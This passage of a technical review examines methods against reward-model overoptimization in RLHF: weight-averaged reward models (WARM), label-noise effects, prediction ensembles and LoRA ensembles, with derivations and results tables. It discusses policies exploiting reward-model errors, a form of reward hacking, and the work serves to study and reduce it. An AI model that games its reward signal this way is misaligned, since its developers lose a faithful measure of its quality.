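$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(\phi_i) = r(\bar\phi) + \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \dots$$

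The left side is the ensemble's mean reward, and the first term on the right is the averaged model's reward. The two are equal to first order. For two members that differ by $\Delta = \phi_1 - \phi_2$, the second-order gap is $\tfrac{1}{8}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, so doubling $\Delta$ quadruples the gap.

A model with only two parameters, whose reward is their product $ab$, shows both cases:

| Members (a, b) | Their rewards | Mean reward | Averaged weights | Reward of the averaged model |
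|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9) | 1.32 and 0.72 | 1.02 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

In the first row, the members' outputs differ by 0.6, but the averaged model's output differs from their mean by only 0.02. In the second row, it differs from the mean by 1, which is half the mean.

Ramé and colleagues' condition for the approximation is that the distance between the members' weights be far below 1. This is hard to apply because the distance depends on how the model is parameterized. Multiplying every $a$ in the first row by ten and dividing every $b$ by ten changes none of the rewards, including the averaged model's, but raises the distance between the members from 0.45 to 4. The important quantity is the size of the second-order gap relative to the differences between the members' scores. A developer can measure both by scoring a few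 hundred responses with every member and with the average.

Those responses should include some from late in reinforcement learning. The matrix $H$ is different for every response, so a small gap on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a small gap on unusual text. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy to find responses that the averaged model scores highly, and the averaged model could score some of these well above the mean of its members' scores. A gap that is the same for every answer to a prompt is harmless because it doesn't change how the answers rank.

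To first order, the averaged model behaves like the mean of its members' scores, so the members' arbitrary zero points matter little and their scores don't need recentring. Differences in scale still matter, as they do when averaging the scores directly.

Any consistent advantage of the averaged model over the mean of the same members' scores must come from the second-order and higher terms. Ramé and colleagues report such an advantage, and they argue that it arises because averaging weakens features that only some runs have learned. Their evidence for this explanation comes mainly from experiments with 25% of the training labels swapped.

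### Results with clean labels

The main experiments use the TL;DR summarization task. The reward models are PaLM-XXS, a very small Google language model. A much larger model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels. It generated written reasoning before choosing between two summaries, and it received each pair in both orders to keep the order from affecting its choice. "Clean" labels are those that nobody swapped on purpose.

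Ramé and colleagues measured the quality of summaries using pairwise comparisons by PaLM-L and scores from a PaLM-XS reward model, which was larger than the models being averaged and pretrained separately. They used no human raters, but cite evidence that PaLM-L's labels are about as good as human ones. However, PaLM-L also labelled the training data, so any odd preference in its labels would count as quality.

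For best-of-n, the WARM paper used a PaLM policy to generate 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts and a T5 policy to generate 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. The summaries WARM chose won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a randomly selected T5 summary, which is a weak baseline when there are up to 1,000 summaries to choose from. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the summaries that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose from 64 candidates won 85.3% of comparisons with the starting policy, although the models and the judge were different.

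The direct comparisons are more informative about averaging. No other way of selecting summaries won more than half of its comparisons against the six-member average. The judge also gave a two-member average higher scores than either of its members, and a six-member average higher scores still. Ramé and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with labels from the PaLM-XS judge instead of PaLM-L, as in the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, and WARM again did best. They caution that this labelling changed how much the members differed.

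These experiments are a weak test of protection against overoptimization. With clean labels, the six-member average's choices kept improving as n rose to 1,000, so there was no collapse to prevent. The result shows that WARM picks better summaries.

Collapse did occur in reinforcement learning. The policy, a PaLM-XS model, was trained with a version of REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and raises the probability of responses that score above an estimated baseline. With a KL penalty of 0.003, the judge's score rose and then fell for every reward model, but it rose higher and fell later for WARM.

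After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on the six-member average beat the starting policy in 99.8% of comparisons, according to PaLM-L. It also won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the single reward model that was most accurate on the 92,000 test pairs. Choosing the single model by accuracy is sensible but doesn't guarantee the best policy. In best-of-n with T5, the second most accurate model picked better summaries than the most accurate one. The gap between WARM and the single model also varied with the length of training and the KL penalty, so the 79.4% is specific to one pair of stopping points.

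WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needed, and Coste and colleagues found the same for full ensembles. A more reliable reward lets the policy move further from its starting point before quality falls, but only if the developer also lowers the penalty. This may be the most useful part of the result for developers, because keeping a penalty tuned for a single reward model could hide much of the gain.

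Averaging all ten members delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four members were individually less accurate. Alternatively, averaging six members may already have removed most of the error that averaging can remove, leaving the errors that all ten share. Comparing averages of six and ten equally accurate members would help distinguish the two explanations.

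### Does it beat an ensemble?

Ramé and colleagues claim that WARM outperforms prediction averaging and uses fewer resources to run. Their ensemble averaged the scores that the two most accurate reward models gave each summary.

The two-member comparison is fair because WARM and the ensemble used the same two models and differed only in how they combined them. WARM did better in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Its lead in best-of-n can't be due to the averaged model giving less spread-out scores, since best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank. Less spread-out scores would make the same KL penalty more restrictive in reinforcement learning, but WARM also reached higher quality than the ensemble when plotted against KL distance, which a stronger penalty alone wouldn't explain if the findings of Gao and colleagues carry over. The main weakness is that the comparison covers one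 pair of members on one task, and the paper doesn't report repeating the reinforcement learning runs with other random seeds.

Comparing a six-member WARM with a two-member ensemble is much less informative, since WARM uses three times as many training runs. A two-member ensemble also probably performs worse than a full one, since Coste and colleagues already saw a noticeable loss with three members.

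A larger ensemble would have been practical for best-of-n. The first two members' scores were already available, so a six-member ensemble needed only four more models to score the same summaries. This would have taken 480,000 more passes through a very small model for the PaLM policy and 4 million for the T5 policy. Memory is a more serious obstacle in reinforcement learning.

Ramé and colleagues also did not try conservative aggregation. They point out that Eisenstein and colleagues found the plain mean about as good as rules that use disagreement. This is a reasonable defence when the ensemble members are fairly reliable and the labels are clean, but a weaker one when the members are small or the labels are noisy. In those settings, Coste and colleagues got clearly better policies from the variance penalty than from the mean.

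The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes. In this setting, averaging two reward models' weights worked better than averaging their scores and needed half the compute for scoring. The experiments did not test whether an average of five or six models also matches a full ensemble of the same models, with scores combined by the mean or a conservative rule.

### What a single averaged model cannot do

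Ramé and colleagues list the lack of a disagreement signal among their method's limits. A developer can recover part of the signal by keeping the members on disk and running them on a sample of the policy's responses. With five members and a 1% sample, this adds about 5% to the compute used for scoring. This check can't correct the reward during training, but a growing spread in the members' scores would show that the policy has started producing responses on which they disagree.

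The members must also have the same architecture and the same pretraining. Reward models of different shapes have no matching parameters to average, and models from separate pretraining runs are likely to have reordered features. An ensemble, by contrast, can combine any reward models that produce a score. Weight averaging therefore rules out varying the pretraining, which helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Baklava adds some diversity, but all its checkpoints come from one supervised run on one pretrained model.

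Like other ways of combining members, averaging their weights keeps the errors that all members share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of members that all judge summaries mainly by length. They suggest that methods that remove such shortcuts during training might also be needed.

The WARM paper proposes two extensions but doesn't test them. Since the training runs never need to communicate, different organizations could train reward models on private preference data and share only the weights. The reward models could also be trained on data from different groups of labellers, and averaging them unequally would then favour one group's preferences over another's. Both extensions require the models to stay connected after training on different data, which a developer would have to check with the interpolation test.

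### Later use in Gemma

Google DeepMind, where WARM was developed, has used it in its Gemma family of open models. The first report, *Gemma* (2024), describes a reward function trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model but doesn't mention weight averaging in its account of RLHF. To limit overoptimization, the team had a larger model compare the policy's answers with those of a baseline.

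The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with "improved versions" of WARM, BOND (which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling) and WARP (which averages the weights of policies instead of reward models). The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code the models wrote and from checking answers to mathematics problems. The main text doesn't describe the improvements to WARM or give the number of reward models averaged.

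In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. That difference corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. But the team had also changed the architecture, the pretraining data, the distillation from a larger model and the other rewards. The ablations in the main text, which vary one component at a time, cover attention layers, long inputs, the size of the teacher model and image processing. None of them compares the averaged reward model with a single one or with an ensemble. Gemma 3 is good evidence that weight averaging is practical for a large developer, but the published results don't show how much it contributed to the improvement.

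Wolf and colleagues merged reward models that had learned from different preference data in successive rounds of retraining. WARM's members all learn from the same preference pairs, so these experiments don't test it directly.

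## How weight averaging handles wrong preference labels

With clean labels, averaging two reward models' weights gives almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues found a clearer difference when they swapped 25% of the training labels. They conclude that weight averaging reduces memorization of wrong labels, and that averaging scores does not improve robustness to label noise. Their experiments support the first claim, although the effect is small with two models, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

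### Accuracy with a quarter of the labels swapped

Ramé and colleagues trained two reward models on the noisy data with the same settings but different data orders. They then used four sets of pairs to compare averaging the models' weights with averaging their scores. On the swapped training pairs, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Pairs | Accuracy of the plotted models | Weight average compared with prediction average |
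|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | about 45–49% | lower, so it reproduces fewer wrong labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | about 89–90% | slightly lower |
| Validation pairs | about 77–78% | similar or higher |
| Test pairs from other policies | about 71–72% | higher |

A model that had memorized nothing would rank the swapped training pairs about as well as the validation pairs, getting about 77% right and agreeing with the wrong label on the other 23%. These models agreed with the wrong label on nearly half. The weight average agreed with it less often than the ensemble did, but still on roughly 45% of the pairs, so averaging two models left most of the memorization in place.

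The gain on new responses was also modest. Models with the same settings reached about 76% on the test pairs when trained on clean labels, so the noise lowered accuracy by about five points, and averaging recovered at most one of them. All the plotted accuracies lie within about a point of each other, although Ramé and colleagues describe the weight average as "far better" than the ensemble on these pairs. The direction of the difference does seem reliable, since they report the same pattern for eight more pairs of models.

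Those eight model pairs differ widely in how much they memorized. If the appendix plots them in the same order throughout, the pair that memorized least agreed with only 32–34% of the swapped labels and scored about 72–72.6% on the test pairs, higher than the weight average in the main experiment. Gentler training settings, such as a lower learning rate, may therefore help as much as averaging two models that memorized heavily.

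The benefit of averaging probably also depends on how long the reward models train. Each run lasted 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about ten passes over the data if each post supplied one pair. Reward models trained for only one pass have less chance to memorize wrong labels, so averaging has less memorization to remove.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with noisy labels

In best-of-n, weight averaging had a larger advantage when the preference labels were noisy. With 1,000 T5 summaries per post, the judge scored the summaries chosen by the six-member average up to about 0.35 points higher than those chosen by the best single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 0.6 points higher when they were noisy. With 8 PaLM summaries, the lead was about 0.14 points with clean labels and 0.25 with noisy ones. In pairwise comparisons by PaLM-L, the weakest alternative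 won against the six-member average about 38% of the time with clean labels and about 30% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, policies trained on weight averages again reached higher judge scores than policies trained on single models or on the two-member ensemble. But with a KL penalty of 0.01, the best scores were still lower with noisy labels (about 7) than with clean ones (about 10). The clean runs lasted longer, which may explain part of the gap. The 79.4% win rate came from clean labels, and Ramé and colleagues report no win rates for the noisy runs. They also argue that an averaged reward changes more smoothly when the text changes slightly, which would make reinforcement learning more stable, but they don't measure this.

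Ramé and colleagues ranked the noisy members by their accuracy on the 92,000 test pairs, whose labels they had not swapped. This favours the method, because a developer with unreliable labels is unlikely to have so large a clean set. With 500 carefully checked pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about two percentage points, which is small enough to reject a bad member but too large to rank similar ones.

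### Why averaging weakens rarely learned features

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) analyses averaged image classifiers with a simplified two-layer model. Ramé and colleagues adapt this model to explain their results.

Suppose a response has several features, such as covering the main point of a post or mentioning a particular name. Feature $j$ is a vector $x_j$, and $z_j$ is the direction that this vector takes in good responses. Each member either learns a feature or ignores it, so $f_{ij}$ is 1 if member $i$ uses feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The member's backbone adds up the features it uses, and its head adds up their directions. The reward is the product of the two:

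$$r_i(x) = \Big(\sum_j f_{ij}\, z_j\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_l f_{il}\, x_l\Big) \approx \sum_j f_{ij}\, z_j^\top x_j$$

The products of different features vanish because their directions are at right angles, and $f_{ij}^2 = f_{ij}$ because $f_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. Write $v_j = z_j^\top x_j$ for the amount that feature $j$ adds to the score of a member that uses it, and $q_j$ for the share of members that do. The mean of the members' scores is then

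$$r_{\text{pred}}(x) \approx \sum_j q_j\, v_j$$

Weight averaging treats the two layers separately. The averaged backbone contains $q_j x_j$ and the averaged head contains $q_j z_j$, so their product is

$$r_{\text{weight}}(x) \approx \sum_j q_j^2\, v_j$$

If each run learns feature $j$ independently with probability $p_j$, then $q_j$ approaches $p_j$ as the number of members grows. The feature then gets weight $p_j$ under prediction averaging and $p_j^2$ under weight averaging. Weight averaging squares the probability because members that never learned the feature dilute it twice, once in the backbone and once in the head.

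Here are four features of equal strength. The last two columns give each feature's share of the total weight.

| Feature | Probability of learning it | Weight, prediction averaging | Weight, weight averaging | Share, prediction averaging | Share, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, usually learned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 39% | 42% |
| Memorized from wrong labels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.5% |
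| Response length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% | 52% |
| Sound, rarely learned | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 13% | 5% |

With a very large number of members, the ratio of the expected weight on the usual sound feature to that on the memorized one rises from 9:1 to 81:1. With six members, the expected weights are 0.825 and 0.025, a ratio of 33:1, and with two the ratio is about 16:1.

Every run learns length, so it keeps its full weight and its share of the total grows. Suppose response A is 2 units better on a sound but rarely learned feature, response B is 0.5 units higher on length, and they are otherwise equal. Prediction averaging scores A higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, while weight averaging scores B higher, by 0.5 to 0.18. In this model, weight averaging shrinks the contribution of any rarely learned feature, even a sound one.

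### How far real reward models fit the assumptions

The derivation's biggest gap is that it contains no wrong labels. In its training data, every feature predicts the correct answer. Ramé and colleagues link rare features to wrong labels in their interpretation, where they suppose that different runs memorize the same wrong label through different details. That is plausible when a pair has many accidental details to fit. If the pair has one striking oddity, most runs may use it, which would make $p$ high.

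The formula for the head also assumes unlimited training data, in which case there would be nothing to memorize. The model therefore can't predict how much memorization occurs or how much averaging reduces it.

Treating unrelated features as perpendicular is a reasonable approximation, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. But length and completeness tend to occur together in real responses, so their vectors probably overlap. A member that uses one would then partly use the other.

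Real members start from the same pretrained model, which already represents many of the relevant features, and fine-tuning changes how strongly each member uses them rather than switching them fully on or off. Suppose member $i$ uses a feature with strength $a_i$ in both layers. Prediction averaging then scales the feature by the mean of $a_i^2$, weight averaging scales it by the square of the mean of $a_i$, and the difference is the variance of the strengths. For two members with strengths 0.8 and 1.2, prediction averaging gives 1.04 and weight averaging gives 1.00. For strengths of 0 and 1, they give 0.5 and 0.25. This graded version fits the experiments better because it predicts a small difference on most text and a larger one where the members disagree.

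Averaging can also go wrong when members' scores have very different scales. Lin and colleagues found that an overconfident fine-tuned model can dominate an average. Reducing its confidence with methods such as label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly short of certainty, raised accuracy by about 1.9 points across five variants of the ImageNet image dataset. A reward model that has memorized many labels may be overconfident in the same way.

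Real reward models have many more than two layers. Ramé and colleagues note that similar assumptions at each of $L$ layers would give a feature weight $p^L$. With 32 layers, a feature that nine runs in ten learn would keep only 3% of its weight, and the averaged model would be far less accurate than measured. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so a feature can pass through a layer that doesn't use it. The conference version of the paper leaves the analysis under weaker assumptions to future work. The $p^2$ rule explains the direction of the effect but doesn't reliably predict its size.

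### Errors that every run learns

A reward model can fit random labeling errors only by memorizing particular pairs, because these errors share no pattern. Systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, follow a pattern that every run can learn, so averaging keeps them.

Changing how each member trains is a more direct remedy for such errors. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, note that reward models often overfit to length and an overly agreeable tone. They measure how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt's meaning from the response, and adjust the training loss accordingly. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%, and led best-of-n to select shorter answers. A developer could train every member this way and then average them.

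Random errors can also affect every run, because WARM's members all train on the same labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of its comparisons. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that several methods for training a policy directly on preferences can favour a poor response that appears in very few comparisons and wins by chance. In their three-option example this happens at least 10% of the time, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't prevent it. Reward models probably have a similar weakness. If one mislabelled pair is the only evidence about an unusual kind of response, all the members may learn the same error from it.

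Giving each member a different random half of the data would help, because a wrong label would reach only about half the members. In the simplified model, its weight would fall to about a quarter. Losing half the data might do little harm. If peak reward follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, going from 300,000 pairs to 150,000 lowers that term by only 3%. Aouad and colleagues found that this square-root trend persisted when 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions, though they suspect that noisy labels require more data before the trend appears clearly. The developer would need to repeat the interpolation test.

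Heavy random label noise may even create a systematic error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained single reward models on human preference data and swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels. The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.39 at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are more likely to mislabel close calls, so uniform swaps like WARM's may understate the harm. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary human error because it reverses every close call, whereas a labeller who can't tell two answers apart is wrong only half the time.

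### Whether ensembles help with noise

Ramé and colleagues base their claim about ensembles mainly on the training pairs with swapped labels, where the ensemble reproduced more wrong labels than the weight average. An ensemble could still score new responses better than a single model. Coste and colleagues used the same noise rate and found that five-member ensembles beat single models, and that conservative aggregation prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

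The simplified model also predicts that prediction averaging helps. Lin and colleagues give the example of a photo of a brown dog on grass. One classifier relies on the background and scores the photo 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow. Another relies on fur and scores it 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the combined prediction is correct.

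Memorized features can cancel in the same way. Suppose there are 100 of them, each ensemble member learns each one with probability 0.1, and each feature adds or subtracts one point at random from the score of a new response. A single member uses about ten of these features, and its typical error is 3.2 points. Averaging the scores of very many members removes about two thirds of that error, leaving 1 point, while averaging their weights reduces it to 0.1.

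Conservative rules, such as taking the minimum score of five ensemble members, might do better than the mean. Consider a single feature. If one run in ten learns a false bonus for it, the probability that all five members learned the bonus, and so that it remains in the minimum, is 0.00001. The minimum therefore blocks false bonuses that a policy could exploit. If nine runs in ten learn a sound bonus, it remains 59% of the time. But a false penalty gets through if any member learned it, which happens 41% of the time when one run in ten learns it. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging only with the mean.

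### How single reward models cope with noise

More recent tests of single reward models suggest that wrong labels affect larger ones less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters stayed close to its noise-free accuracy on two benchmarks with 25% random label corruption. Ramé and colleagues used very small reward models, so averaging may help larger ones less.

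Accuracy doesn't always reveal the damage that wrong labels do. For Wu's models, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 50% swapped, picking the best of 64 responses was no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer testing an averaged model on noisy data should therefore check the responses it selects as well as its accuracy.

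Changing the training loss is another option, and it requires only one training run. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $C$, where $z$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon C$$

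With ε = 0.25, the expected loss on noisy labels is half the clean loss plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. This doesn't hold for the usual Bradley-Terry loss, because its values for the original and flipped labels add up to 2.25 when the score difference is 2 and to 1.39 when it is zero. The argument also assumes every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, so it fits poorly when errors cluster on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

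Other methods estimate the label noise and correct for it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares several on data with flipped labels. One of them, CCR, raised $R^2$ (the share of the variation in true scores that the model explains) from 0.09 to 0.17 on the HelpSteer dataset and from 0.64 to 0.71 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These methods change how a reward model trains, so a developer could use them to train each model before averaging the weights.

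## Giving each member its own LoRA adapter

A weight-averaged reward model gives one score per response, so a developer can't see where its members' scores would have differed. A LoRA ensemble keeps the members separate and returns several rewards per response, but each member needs its own pass through the backbone. In best-of-n sampling with small n, a LoRA ensemble has matched a full ensemble. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, and the LoRA ensemble did badly in one outside test.

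### Building the ensemble in two stages

Zhang and colleagues build the ensemble in this order:

1. Start from a language model that already follows instructions, and add one randomly initialized head per member.
2. Train the whole backbone and all the heads together on the first part of the preference data.
3. Freeze the backbone. Give each member an adapter, and train only that adapter and the member's head on the rest of the data.
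4. Run every member on each response and take the mean of the rewards.

Each stage lasts one pass over its data. The learning rate is 0.000003 for the full backbone and 0.00005 for the adapters.

They added step 2 because adapters alone performed poorly on a backbone with no reward training. Such a backbone has learned only to predict text, and a small low-rank change may not be enough to make its features a good measure of quality, particularly with little data. Their preference data came from AlpacaFarm, an RLHF research package with only about 10,000 instructions for preference data.

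Other groups have skipped the first stage. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters directly on a Llama 2 model that had no reward training, and the ensemble ranked pairs more accurately than a fully fine-tuned model. *RewardUQ* also covers LoRA ensembles that start from general-purpose models. A developer with plenty of preference data should therefore try adapters alone before paying for a full training run.

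Another drawback of the first stage is that every member inherits the errors the shared backbone learns in it. Suppose the backbone overrates a certain kind of response by 2 points after step 2, and three adapters change this error to 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1. The mean reward is still 1.8 points too high. The standard deviation of the scores is only about 0.24, so subtracting it leaves an error of almost 1.6. The members' scores are close because they all started from the same error. The second part of the data can correct this error, but only if it contains enough pairs that expose it.

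### The comparison with a full ensemble

Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles of all three kinds on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They evaluated each policy with AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with a GPT-3 model's. In best-of-n sampling with n = 50, 100 and 200, the full and LoRA ensembles had the highest win rates. In PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best, but that comparison left out the full ensemble because its reward models didn't fit in memory.

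They repeated the best-of-n experiments with ten random seeds, so the tie there is fairly credible. But the optimization was mild. Selecting the best of 200 answers corresponds to at most 4.3 nats of KL divergence, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 answers that Coste and colleagues used. An ensemble's advantage in avoiding overoptimization may appear only under stronger optimization.

The second benchmark, MT-Bench, has conversations with two turns, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10:

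| Ensemble, as labelled in the results | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Separate linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

Zhang and colleagues write that these are scores of policies trained with PPO, but also that they couldn't run the full ensemble in PPO. They don't explain the first row, which might come from PPO with a single reward model or from best-of-n with the full ensemble. The 4.16 is therefore not reliable evidence that a LoRA ensemble beats a full one in reinforcement learning.

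The 0.15 lead over separate heads is also uncertain. It is about one standard error of the difference if the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, and about two if they are standard deviations across the five PPO runs.

The designs also used the data differently. All of them trained on the same two sets of preferences, one with noisy labels and one with human labels, but only the LoRA ensemble trained in two phases, first the backbone on the noisy labels and then the adapters on the human labels. Finishing on the better labels could improve any reward model. A fair comparison would train the members of the full ensemble in the same order, and would include a single model with one adapter to measure the effect of the order by itself.

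Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, and found no significant difference from using the mean alone. This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found in best-of-n sampling, but not what Zhai and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

### Pushing the adapters apart

Zhai and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA ensemble estimated uncertainty poorly. They suspected that its members were too similar, since an adapter makes only a limited change to a shared model, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters.

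An adapter's update to a weight matrix is $BA$. The matrix $A$ has r rows and determines which directions of the input the adapter reads. The method stacks the $A$ matrices of all the members on top of each other and computes

$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the adapters use the same few directions, only a few singular values are above zero. The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by it prevents training from raising the ratio just by making every weight larger.

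Take two adapters of rank 1 with a two-dimensional input. The first has $A_1 = (1, 0)$:

| $A_2$ | Singular values of the stack | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.26 and 0.63 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training for a higher ratio thus turns the second adapter away from the first until they are perpendicular. Computing the singular values slows training, which Zhai and colleagues list as a limitation.

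The term has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. It can stop training from pulling the adapters together, but it can't push them much further apart than they were at the start, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Five adapters of rank 32 on an input of width 4,096 have 160 rows between them, so the largest possible ratio is √160, or 12.65. A random start gives about 12.59, which is within half a percent of that maximum. Yet the members' features are identical at the start, because $B$ is zero and the adapters have no effect. The ratio measures how much the adapters differ in the input directions they use, and two adapters that use different directions can still give a response the same score.

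The rest of the objective also affects disagreement. Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the mean of the members' rewards, whereas each member of the full ensembles above had its own loss. Suppose one member scores the preferred response 5 points higher than the rejected one, and two others wrongly score it 1 point lower. The mean difference is 1, so the loss is 0.31. With separate losses, the average loss would be 0.88, and training would strongly correct the two wrong members. Joint training lets members disagree on familiar pairs as long as their mean is right. This probably makes the standard deviation larger everywhere, and a conservative rule that relies on one member, such as the minimum, would be risky with such an ensemble.

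### Accuracy and overoptimization

Zhai and colleagues measured the accuracy of five-member ensembles on held-out preference pairs. They trained the smaller model on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and the larger one on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

| Reward model | OPT, about 330 million parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 0.694 | 0.685 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.710 |
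| LoRA ensemble with the nuclear-norm term | 0.697 | 0.720 |

The table compares the LoRA ensembles with one fully fine-tuned model, but not with a fully fine-tuned ensemble or a single LoRA model. Fine-tuning all 7 billion parameters may overfit the preference data, so using one adapter might account for much of the gain from 0.685 to 0.710. The nuclear-norm term adds one more percentage point, which would be about the standard error of each accuracy on a test set of, say, 2,000 pairs.

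They also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share that were right. For the Llama models it falls from 0.515 to 0.496 with the LoRA ensemble and to 0.485 with the extra term. These values are too high to be ordinary calibration errors. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance and ranked 69% of them correctly would have an error of only 0.19. One possible cause is that the paper groups pairs by the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. If that difference keeps its sign, almost every group contains only correct rankings or only wrong ones, and the result mostly measures how small the differences are. It is safer to disregard this part of the evidence. (*RewardUQ* avoids the problem by including every test pair in both orders, and reports errors below 0.1.)

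The reinforcement learning results are more useful. In the summarization experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against the 330-million-parameter ensemble, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the data and judged the results. When the policy trained on the mean reward, it overoptimized badly, even though the ensemble had the nuclear-norm term. Zhai and colleagues then changed the reward to

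$$\bar r - \beta_2\,(u - \bar u)$$

where $\bar r$ is the members' mean reward, $u$ is their standard deviation on the response and $\bar u$ is the average standard deviation on all responses so far. With this penalty the gold score no longer fell, in experiments with four random seeds. The members' mean reward ended up lower than without the penalty, as one would expect if the policy had stopped chasing responses that only some members overrated.

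This agrees with the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, in which small reward models and noisy labels made the plain mean a poor choice. It may also explain why Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from a penalty. Their reward models were about twenty times larger, and their policies may not have been optimized far enough for the mean to fail.

It is less clear that the nuclear-norm term is necessary. During training, disagreement within the ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly and then couldn't separate good responses from overoptimized ones. With the term, disagreement rose gradually, which makes it more useful as a warning signal. But Zhai and colleagues don't show a policy trained with the penalty on an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so we can't tell whether the term improves the final policy.

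They also found that the whole method reached higher gold scores on both tasks than standard RLHF with one fully fine-tuned reward model. For dialogue, the gold model had 3 billion parameters, while the reward models it was used to evaluate had 7 billion. They chose it because it had trained on more data, but part of that data was the same collection of Anthropic dialogues, so it may share the reward models' errors.

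### An outside test

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), a separate group, reimplemented this LoRA ensemble as a baseline in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Their own method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from the last-layer features of a single reward model. They trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and compared the answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

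| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: AdvPO won / lost | TL;DR: AdvPO won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one 7-billion-parameter reward model | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| Full ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with penalty | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| LoRA ensemble of five members, rank 32, with penalty | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84% / 16% |

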